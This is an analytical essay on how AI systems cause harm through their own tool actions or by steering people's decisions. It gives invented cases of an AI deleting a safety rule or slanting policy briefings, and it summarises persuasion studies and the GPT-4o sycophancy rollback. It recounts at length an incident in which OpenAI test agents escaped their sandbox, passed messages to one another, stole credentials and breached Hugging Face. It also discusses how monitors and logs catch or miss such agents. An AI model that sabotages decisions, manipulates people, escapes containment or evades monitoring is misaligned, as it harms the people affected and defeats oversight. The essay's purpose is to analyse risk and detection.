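# Harm through an AI's advice and harm through its own actions: speed, attribution and detectability

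## Two routes from an AI's output to harm

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models, and businesses and public bodies use them as assistants. Sometimes a person asks the assistant for advice, reads the answer and decides what to do. In other deployments, the model's text includes commands that other software carries out, so the model can edit files, run code or send messages with no person in between. Engineers call this kind of access a tool, and a model that uses tools over many steps an agent.

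An AI's output can lead to harm through direct action or conversational influence. *Direct action* is an effect the AI produces itself through tools. *Conversational influence* is harm that occurs only because a person acts on what an AI told them. The two differ in speed and in the traces they leave, which affects whether anyone can intervene before the harm becomes catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

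### One goal, two chains

Suppose an agency requires an automatic shut-off valve on every new gas pipeline, and an AI system at work inside the agency has the goal of getting rid of the requirement. ("Goal" here means only the outcome toward which the system's outputs consistently push. It implies nothing about awareness, and the goal may have come from a person.)

The agency enforces the requirement through software, which checks each permit application against a file of conditions and rejects any pipeline without the valve. The AI maintains that software. One night it deletes the valve condition from the file, and the next morning the software approves a pipeline without a valve. No official has changed their mind, and the requirement is still law. Somebody may discover the change by comparing the file with last week's version, or an inspector may find a pipeline without a valve. The agency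 then restores the condition, cuts off the AI's access and recalls the permits.

In another case, the AI has no access to the file and writes briefings instead. For months it puts the industry's cost estimates at the top and reduces the accident reports to a sentence near the end. When an official asks what other countries do, it lists the ones that have no valve rule. Every sentence it writes may be true, but by spring the officials believe the valve costs more than it is worth and begin the procedure for repealing the rule.

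| Link | Direct action | Conversational influence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A command that deletes one line | Months of selective briefings |
| Channel | Write access to the permit software | Memos and a chat window |
| Human decision | None | Officials conclude that the rule should go |
| Actor | The AI agent | The agency |
| Effect | Software approves pipelines without valves | The law stops requiring valves |
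| Discovery | Someone compares versions of the file | Someone compares the briefings with the evidence behind them |
| Response | Restore the line, recall the permits | Brief the officials again, make the rule again |

The briefing chain, unlike the file chain, depends on convincing a person, who can refuse. In the United States, that refusal can happen at several points. An agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule in detail, and courts can strike down a rule whose reasoning does not hold up (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). But once officials are convinced, the reasons are recorded as their own.

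The agency is invented, but real officials do use AI to draft rules. *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published in Salon, reports that the US Department of Transportation plans to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini model, and that its general counsel told colleagues a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, not yet published. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on the ChatGPT transcripts of the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, who used the chatbot to write laws and policies for some 20,000 residents. These cases show that officials act on what models write, but not whether a model has ever used such a position to steer them.

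They also suggest that the human check can weaken. Department staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading, and Ascher reads the plan as letting the model make the decisions. If an official signs a draft without weighing it, a human has still formally made the decision but is unlikely to filter out much of what the model gets wrong.

### Terms

A *developer* trains a model. An *operator* is the business or other organization that deploys it and writes its standing instructions, which users normally don't see. A *transcript* is the stored text of a conversation or agent run, including any tool calls. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads transcripts or logs and flags suspicious ones. Its *false positive rate* is the share of innocent transcripts it wrongly flags. Innocent transcripts are so numerous that even a 1% rate produces many false alarms, with 10,000 for every million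 innocent transcripts read.

*Steering* means pushing a person toward an option without telling them why. Anthropic uses the term *decision sabotage* for an AI shaping the information decision-makers receive so that they decide as it prefers. The slanted briefings are an example.

Steering differs slightly from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that plants false beliefs. It describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals and giving the person reasons that can survive scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Defining steering by the undisclosed reason avoids part of that dispute, since a briefing containing only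 true sentences still counts as steering if a hidden aim determined which sentences were included.

The remaining terms concern time and blame. *Latency* is the time from an AI's output to the harm it causes. The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can undo or contain the harm. The *intervention window* is whatever time remains before that moment once detection and response have taken their share:

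$$W = T - D - R$$

Here $T$ is the time from the output to the point of no return, $D$ the time people need to detect the problem and $R$ the time they need to respond. A long $T$ helps only if detection leaves enough time to respond. The figures in the following examples are invented. If the deleted line becomes irreversible after ten days, and the agency needs one day to spot it and one to fix it, eight days remain. If the briefings become irreversible after 24 months, and the agency needs 20 months to notice and six to make the rule again, it would finish two months too late. If it noticed after three months instead, it would have 15 months to spare.

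*Attribution* means establishing that a harm came from a given AI system, and whose goal the system was serving.

### Four questions that people run together

When someone says that an AI manipulated officials into dropping a rule, the sentence contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was there steering?
2. Did it change a decision?
3. Did the decision cause harm?
4. Whose goal was it?

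A small commercial example shows the difference between steering a customer, changing the customer's decision and doing harm. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) set up an airline's chat assistant and had a customer ask whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, adding that money was extremely tight. With no sales instruction, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When its standing instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. This was steering, but whether it changed a decision depends on what the customer would otherwise have done. It did harm if the customer would have been better off with the larger sum, which is likely here but does not follow from the steering. The experimenters could attribute the goal to the operator because they had run the same model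 with and without the sales instruction.

Outside a laboratory, nobody has that second run, and a reply that pushes an option does not by itself show where the push came from. Across nine open-source models, Jiang and colleagues found that 54.1% of replies pushed the chosen option when the operator openly gave the model that goal, and 13.9% did so when the model was given no goal. Someone who blames the operator after reading a single reply that pushes the option will therefore sometimes be wrong.

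One also cannot infer the effect of steering from how bad the text looks. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They gave the model a covert goal in two versions. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they did not ask for those tactics and told it not to deceive. A control group read static cards that leaned one way. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic under the first instruction and 8.8% under the milder one. Both versions moved people more than the cards did on three of four measures, and the difference between their effects was not significant. In the health experiments, the milder version did worse than the cards at strengthening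 beliefs that people already leaned toward.

The second question is what would have happened without the AI's advice. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. She adds that it varies with the person, the setting and the length of the exposure. If the officials at the pipeline agency had disliked the valve rule from the start, the briefings might have changed nothing, and a transcript full of slanted memos would prove only an attempt to influence them.

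Harm also needs separate proof. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs a person whatever the outcome, because it subverts their reasoning. They call this "process harm" and distinguish it from "outcome harm", which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. Catastrophe is a matter of outcomes, and dishonesty does not always make them worse. For example, an agency might repeal a useless rule for dishonest reasons without making anyone less safe.

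The goal behind a harm may belong to someone other than the model or the operator. Anthropic considers whether an outside adversary might have planted hidden behaviour in a model that a government uses. The company had seen no successful attack of this kind and thought one unlikely to work, but said it knew too little about how governments use its models to be confident of catching one.

### One model on both routes

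The same model can cause harm by both routes. Anthropic's definition of sabotage covers an AI that tampers with an organisation's systems or its decision-making, and its list of risk pathways includes both. Claude Opus 4.6, the model the company assessed in most detail, writes code inside Anthropic, and the company expects major governments to use it too. In the invented agency, an AI that can both write memos and change data could slant a memo and then delete the accident table it was based on. If the agency finds evidence of one kind of tampering, it should review the AI's work for the other.

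Some cases fall between the two routes. A useful test is whether the harm would still have happened if everyone who received the AI's words had ignored them. If a user asks a chatbot for a program, pastes the answer into a computer and runs it, any harm counts as conversational influence, because it would not have happened if the user had ignored the answer. But a user who cannot read code has decided only to trust the chatbot, without judging what the program does. The damage can then follow as quickly as if the AI had run the program itself, while the chatbot's transcript ends with the code and does not show that anyone ran it.

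An agent emailing a stranger to persuade them is a mixed case. Sending the email is a direct action that leaves a tool call in the log, but the harm depends on how the stranger responds. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that, during test runs in July 2026, invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do. Such a case is best treated as a chain that includes both the direct action and the persuasion, because the tool call may be easy to find even when the persuasion is not. The stranger also never chose to consult an AI and may not know that one wrote the message.

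### Steering, error and flattery

A briefing that leaves out half the accident reports does the same damage whatever the cause. The AI may have misread a table. It may have noticed that the official dislikes the valve rule and supplied what the official wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Or the omission may serve a goal that nobody disclosed to the official, and only this third case is steering.

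A model can change people's minds without any goal of doing so. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) deliberately leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, though Google had no intention of convincing him. Anthropic lists innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of sabotage, along with dangerous goals that a model pursues persistently or only occasionally.

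*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) defines sycophancy by its orientation toward pleasing the user, so a sycophantic answer may be accurate. Flattery can also be a means of steering the user. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, has one category for agreeing with a user's mistaken idea to cater to them and another for using praise and false empathy to build trust for a preset goal. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) raises a related possibility, that a model might sound agreeable while the substance of what it says works against the user's beliefs, in which case the user may not recognise the influence.

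One memo will rarely show whether carelessness, flattery or steering toward repeal is at work, but many memos might. Careless errors should vary in direction, some favouring the valve and some not. Flattery should vary with the reader, so that an official who likes the rule gets a different briefing from one who hates it. Steering should favour repeal whoever is reading. Even a consistent bias toward repeal is not conclusive, since training can leave a model with a bias that serves nobody's purpose.

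### Which is easier to catch?

The main question is whether slow, spread-out influence is easier or harder to catch than direct action before the damage becomes catastrophic.

Harm through an AI's advice is arguably easier to catch than harm through its own actions. If an AI briefs officials for months to get a rule repealed, each briefing is another chance for it to slip or for an official to check a claim against its source. The repeal then has to get past colleagues, the public and perhaps a judge, whereas an AI that deletes a line itself needs nobody's approval. A fast enough action might be over before anyone reads the alert.

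Harm through advice may be harder to detect because it leaves less definite evidence. If an AI deletes a line from a file, anyone with the old version can see that the line is gone. A slanted briefing breaks no access rule and may contain no false statement, and the people best placed to object may have learned what they know about valves from the same AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. An investigator will struggle to reconstruct how officials came to a view if the officials cannot do so themselves.

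In terms of the intervention window, the slow route has a larger $T$ and very probably a larger $D$. Its $R$ is also larger, because repeating a rulemaking takes longer than restoring a file. Which of the three grows fastest is an empirical question.

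## How quickly each route does damage, and what can be undone

An AI agent with the right access can delete a thousand files in a second, and if last night's backup is good, staff may have them all back by lunchtime. A chatbot might need twenty minutes to talk an employee into posting a customer database on a public website, but once strangers have downloaded it, nobody can get it back. The slower event does more lasting damage, so whether people can step in before a catastrophe depends on how long the harm takes to become irreversible.

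The intervention window, $W = T - D - R$, combines the two. Detection time $D$, like $T$, is measured from the AI's first harmful output. Response time $R$ runs from detection until the response has taken effect. If $W$ is negative, people's response takes effect too late.

### Three cases in days

The figures in these cases are invented.

An agent is moving through a company's network toward the backups. After two days it will overwrite the last good copy of the company's records, which will then be permanently lost. The security team notices after one day but needs two more to find and close every account the agent has opened.

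Suppose an assistant advises the staff of a health ministry, and for months its answers favour closing a laboratory that stores samples from past epidemics. The ministry plans to close the laboratory and burn the samples on day 180. Once someone notices the slant, it takes 60 days to recheck the evidence, brief the staff again and get the closure withdrawn. Noticing it on day 150 is therefore too late to save the samples, but if someone notices it on day 90, the closure can be withdrawn by day 150.

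| Case | $T$ | $D$ | $R$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Influence campaign, noticed on day 150 | 180 | 150 | 60 | −30 |
| Influence campaign, noticed on day 90 | 180 | 90 | 60 | +30 |

The campaign takes ninety times as long as the attack to become irreversible. The ministry can still act a month too late to reverse the harm, because for most of that time it doesn't know that anything is wrong.

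Rearranging the formula gives $T - R$ as the latest useful time for detection. For the campaign, that is day 120. For the tool attack, it is day 0, so even immediate detection would leave the company no time to spare. Better detection alone is not enough, and the company needs either a faster response, such as software that suspends a suspicious account without waiting for a person, or a barrier that keeps the agent away from the backups. The ministry can keep its 60-day response if somebody notices the campaign in the first four months.

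A slower harm is easier to stop only if detection and response do not slow down in proportion. If all three times grow by the same factor, $W$ is multiplied by that factor and keeps its sign. If the tool attack took 180 days to reach the point of no return, with detection on day 90 and a response that took another 180 days, the company would be 90 days too late instead of one. In the example where the ministry succeeds, it detects the problem halfway to the point of no return, as the company did. It succeeds because its response takes only a third of the total time to that point, while the company's takes as long as the total.

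Real cases are more complicated than this. $R$ probably grows with $D$, because every extra month of slanted answers leaves more staff to brief again and more documents to check. People may still get hurt when $W$ is positive, because a positive $W$ means only that people can stop or reverse the harm they care most about. People also usually learn the value of $T$ too late to use it. Nobody at the ministry knows on day 90 that day 180 is the deadline.

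### From a conversation to an official act

Conversational influence typically changes what an institution does in four stages: a conversation, a change of belief, a decision, and an institutional act such as a signed contract or a new rule. The total delay is the sum of the time each stage takes, and those times differ greatly.

An AI's advice can do damage in a quarter of an hour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A web application then randomly matched them with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and they rated the proposal again after the chat. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a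 median of 14 minutes.

In that time, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. Ordinary members of the public managed 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition managed 8.3, though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

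The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes, which lets it get through more of its case before the chat ends. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how much people changed their views. The experiments show how fast an AI arguing for a position can change a belief, but they don't measure how fast an assistant could do so by slanting the advice it gives to people who already rely on it.

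The next stage can be just as short. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations averaged seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

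The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed the most minds also collected the most signatures. Across the 15 versions tested in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to shift opinions, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did.

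This complicates the four stages, because an AI can skip the slow work of changing a belief if it can find people who already agree and get them to act. In the invented ministry, an official may have wanted to close the laboratory for years but never got round to writing the proposal. An assistant that offers to draft it this afternoon shortens $T$ by months without changing anyone's mind.

Advice can also change the decision of someone who never spoke to the AI. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments, in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.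 Doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to give patients with access a prescription, against a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to order them a test, against a baseline of 23%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's lean towards tests over drugs to caution about legal liability. A developer could be sued if a recommended drug harms a patient, whereas the cost of an unnecessary test falls on somebody else. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not prove it. The pattern also does not amount to harm, since the researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term, and fewer prescriptions may well have been a good thing in a setting where doctors overprescribe. It does show how quickly advice can take effect, because the chatbot's lean reached doctors through their patients and changed prescriptions by the next appointment. The effect was concentrated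 among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and largely absent among those who insisted on their own authority.

The last stage is usually the slowest. In the pipeline example, most of the delay comes from the procedure for repealing a rule, and little from persuading officials. Drafting with AI would speed up the writing but would not shorten a court case.

Many consequential acts have no such procedure. A hospital manager can cancel an order with an email, and an engineer can switch off an alarm. If one person has the authority to act alone, an AI can persuade them and they can act within an afternoon. Conversational influence is therefore slow only when an institution's procedures make it slow.

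### One model and many conversations

For some harms, persuading one official isn't enough. Changing the result of an election or the habits of a profession takes a great many people, and the time needed to reach them depends on how many conversations can happen at once. If $N$ people each need a conversation lasting $m$ minutes, and $c$ conversations run side by side, the talking takes

$$t = \frac{N \times m}{c}$$

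Suppose a campaign wants a 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people. A thousand canvassers talking without a break for eight hours a day would hold about 34,000 conversations daily and need roughly 290 days. A single AI model can hold as many conversations at once as the available computers can run, so the campaign would take a week if all ten million people opened a chat during that week.

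Real fundraising is slower still. The firm that supplied the canvassers for Hackenburg and colleagues collected money for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. By comparison, about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI figures that Chen and colleagues cite.

A thousand canvassers also differ from one another, and some will argue badly or quietly disagree with the script. Copies of one model share the same training, so any slant they have is the same and reaches everybody in the same week. Parallel conversations shrink $T$ but do not by themselves shrink $D$ or $R$.

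Elections make the problem worse because the damage can't be undone after the vote. An effort that starts ten days before the vote has a $T$ of ten days, however gentle it is. A commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describes experiments in which a conversation favouring one candidate raised support for that candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising does on average. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* puts the number of American participants at over 2,300. They chatted for roughly six minutes about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the late summer of 2024. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. Most people who move that far will still vote as they had planned,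 so the change in vote share would be smaller than those figures, but in a close race a few changed votes can be enough to decide the result.

A serious objection to these calculations is that people have to choose to have the conversations. The researchers who ran the persuasion trials raise this objection themselves. They paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would spend 14 minutes in a political argument with an AI without being paid. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) offers a little evidence to the contrary. Its participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. They stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes on average, but they had already signed up for a study.

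Low uptake diluted the chatbot's average effect in the hospital experiment. Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 percentage points among those who did. The headline result of 4.6 points is the average over everyone with access, including those who never used it.

How much this objection matters depends on who is doing the influencing. An outside campaigner has to find an audience and get past platforms' checks on automated accounts. An assistant that people already consult doesn't have to find an audience, because its users start the conversation, but it does have to wait for a relevant question. An assistant biased about epidemic laboratories, for example, will get few chances to express that bias to the general public and many inside a health ministry.

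### How long a changed mind lasts

If beliefs drifted back within a week, influence would partly undo itself, and slow institutions would be fairly safe from it. Several research teams have followed up with their participants to see whether this happens.

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In the *Nature* experiments on candidates, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

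The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

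These numbers do not fit a steady rate of forgetting. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the one-month figure suggests, only about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. Either most of the loss comes early and a small remainder lasts, or the two sets of trials differ in some important way, such as the models they used. The estimate of 1.9 points is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

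Two smaller studies found no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks after a conversation designed to make them more open about the limits of their knowledge, and the effect was practically identical on day 0 and day 14. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that about 50 people had moved further in the chatbot's direction after two weeks than straight after the chat. I would not rely much on the second result, which barely reached statistical significance after two outliers were removed. Both studies also covered only two weeks, so neither contradicts the losses that the larger trials measured after one month or more.

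An attempt to influence an institution only needs a belief to last until the person acts on it. Someone who signs a petition seven minutes into a chat may have lost interest by the following month, but the signature remains. In the 2026 donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. After a ten-minute conversation with an AI, they gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. When participants were offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect, but the charity kept the original donations.

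Fading should matter more where an institution acts slowly. One conversation in January would have little effect on a vote in October. Fading may matter less in the invented ministry, because its staff consult the assistant every week. Gausen holds that influence accumulates over repeated exposure. If so, the single-conversation trials underestimate it. Hackenburg and his co-authors leave to future work the question of whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or compound it.

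The hospital experiment provides rare evidence of what happens when the advice stops. Doctors who had seen patients with chatbot access immediately returned to practising like their colleagues, and they had never treated their other patients differently. In the following months, the patients who had chatbot access were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to get diagnostic tests, while the drop in their prescriptions faded. Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it does at least show that one piece of advice can have two effects that wear off at different rates.

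### What people can reverse

Stopping the source of a harm is usually quicker than repairing the damage already done, and an organisation can easily mistake the first for the second.

| What happened | What people can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An agent used stolen credentials | Revoke them | Whatever the agent did while they worked |
| An agent altered or deleted files | Restore a clean backup | Decisions that people or software based on the wrong version |
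| An agent leaked private data | Close the leak | Copies in other people's hands |
| An agent copied a model's weights to an outside machine | Block further copying | A working copy beyond the developer's control |
| An assistant gave slanted advice | Replace the model and correct the advice | Some of the changed beliefs, and the decisions people took |

Direct action causes both the easiest and the hardest harms in this table to undo. Revoking a password takes minutes, and a restored file is as good as the original. But a developer can't recall a copy of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that define the model, once it is on someone else's machines. Anyone with a full copy and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and make more copies. Medical records and weapon designs can't be recalled either once a stranger has a copy.

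Damage from advice mostly falls between these extremes. An agency can reinstate a repealed rule, and a patient can fill a prescription they skipped. But someone has to make the new decision, and that takes time and money. Officials who have defended a policy in public may also be reluctant to admit that they adopted it on a chatbot's advice. Some decisions can't be undone, such as burning samples or operating on a patient.

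It is also harder to list what needs repair after harmful advice. A technician can find every altered file by comparing two versions of a disk, but a developer with every transcript cannot tell from them who believed the advice, who acted on it and whom they told.

Whether harm can be undone depends less on the route than on the last step that causes it. Gausen points out that influencing a person can be a step in other threats, including the theft of a model's weights. An AI that lacks permission to copy its own weights might persuade an employee who has permission to do it. The harm would then count as conversational influence, but it would be as permanent as harm from any direct action. Anthropic's risk assessment also separates threats by whether anyone can reverse them.

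### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a model because of the way it talked to people. The company published the dates, so the episode is a useful test of these distinctions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked harmless had combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

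VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

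Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the release, and the full response took about two more. That is fast for any organisation, but the problem was relatively easy to detect because the flattery was obvious enough for ordinary users to complain about and had no hidden aim behind it.

OpenAI's checks before release had failed to stop the sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch on the strength of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch.

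The five days can't be compared with a single point of no return, because that point differed between users. A user who shrugged off a flattering chat never reached it. To take an invented example, a user who quit a job on the Friday evening because ChatGPT called the plan brilliant might have reached it within hours, before anyone at OpenAI had noticed a problem. When one model advises a great many people, $W$ can be positive for most of them and negative for some. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a very small share of them is a large number of people.

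The rollback changed the model's later answers, but it could not withdraw those people had already read or undo anything they had done because of them. OpenAI's two posts set out better tests, more cautious launches and more user control over the chatbot's personality. Neither describes an attempt to find or contact people who had acted on bad advice.

It is hard to say how much lasting harm there was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary written soon afterwards, cites a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Its author would like to know how often this happens, and thinks the problem existed before the update but became much worse with it. If so, the rollback returned users to a version with a milder form of the same fault.

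OpenAI could replace the model for everyone within a day because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. A developer that had published the weights for download would have had to post a corrected version and ask people to switch.

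## What tool-based actions leave in the logs

People noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because so many of them were reading its answers. When an agent acts through tools, often nobody is watching, so discovery depends on automatic logs and on someone checking them.

### Who records what

When an agent runs a command, the software connecting the model to its tools normally saves the command and its result in the transcript. The transcript may also include the model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a task before acting. The host, the machine that runs the command, keeps system logs of which accounts logged in, which programs started and which files changed. Network logs list the other machines the host contacted and how much data it sent. If the agent reaches somebody else's computers, the owner's logs also record the connection.

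In the invented pipeline agency, the AI's transcript might contain a command, run at 2.14 a.m., that deletes the valve condition from a file. The permit server's log would show the AI's account changing that file in the same minute, and last week's backup would still contain the condition. Together, these records show when the act happened, what it targeted and what it changed. An investigator can also check them against one another. If the server logged a change and the transcript has no matching command, the investigator knows that something is wrong with the transcript.

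This check works only if the records are independent. An agent that controls a machine may be able to alter the logs stored there, but if another company holds a copy, the agent would also have to break into that company's systems to alter it. Each holder also has information the others lack. Usually only the developer can read the chain of thought, and the victim is best placed to know what the agent took.

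### Noise

An action is noisy if it sets off alarms or fails in ways that a computer records. Failures are often more revealing than successes. Someone who logs in with a stolen password looks like the account's owner in the log, but failed attempts by one account to log in to forty systems in an hour are hard to mistake for ordinary work.

Agents can make a great many attempts because each one costs them little. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of raising an alarm that somebody follows up, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one such alarm in $n$ attempts is then

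$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a value chosen for illustration, a hundred attempts give about a 10% chance of discovery and a thousand give 63%. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, recovered after an intrusion. If each action had been an independent attempt with the same chance of raising an alarm, discovery would have been practically certain.

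Real attempts are not independent, though. If nobody monitors part of a network, ten thousand failures there raise no alarm. Staff who have explained away one alarm will probably explain away the next one of the same kind.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face caught that intrusion on its own systems, but it took another week to establish that the agents behind it were OpenAI's. OpenAI explains in an August 2026 technical report that it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

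Signs of trouble had been appearing for weeks. On 12 May agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and around 26 May an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the store as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because hacking looked normal to them in a test whose purpose is hacking.

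The agents then sent so much traffic through the store that it crashed on 4 July. This time responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access, took the store offline and replaced it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

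By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July agents extracted the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon they began running their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access across several groups of machines. By early on 13 July they had also copied private source code.

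Hugging Face cut them off that day. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company uses language models to sort through its security data and that several signals together exposed the intrusion. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. It reported the break-in to the police and other authorities as a crime by persons unknown.

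OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity. The activity came from agents breaking into OpenAI's own servers and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

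The companies could connect the two investigations because their records contained the same credentials, server name and storage account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after the victim's disclosure. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, because the alarm that led to the match was about something else.

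### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Hugging Face had a log of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* groups the 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters, using logs that the agents had left on an outside code sandbox. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the action log in hours, when the work would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines.

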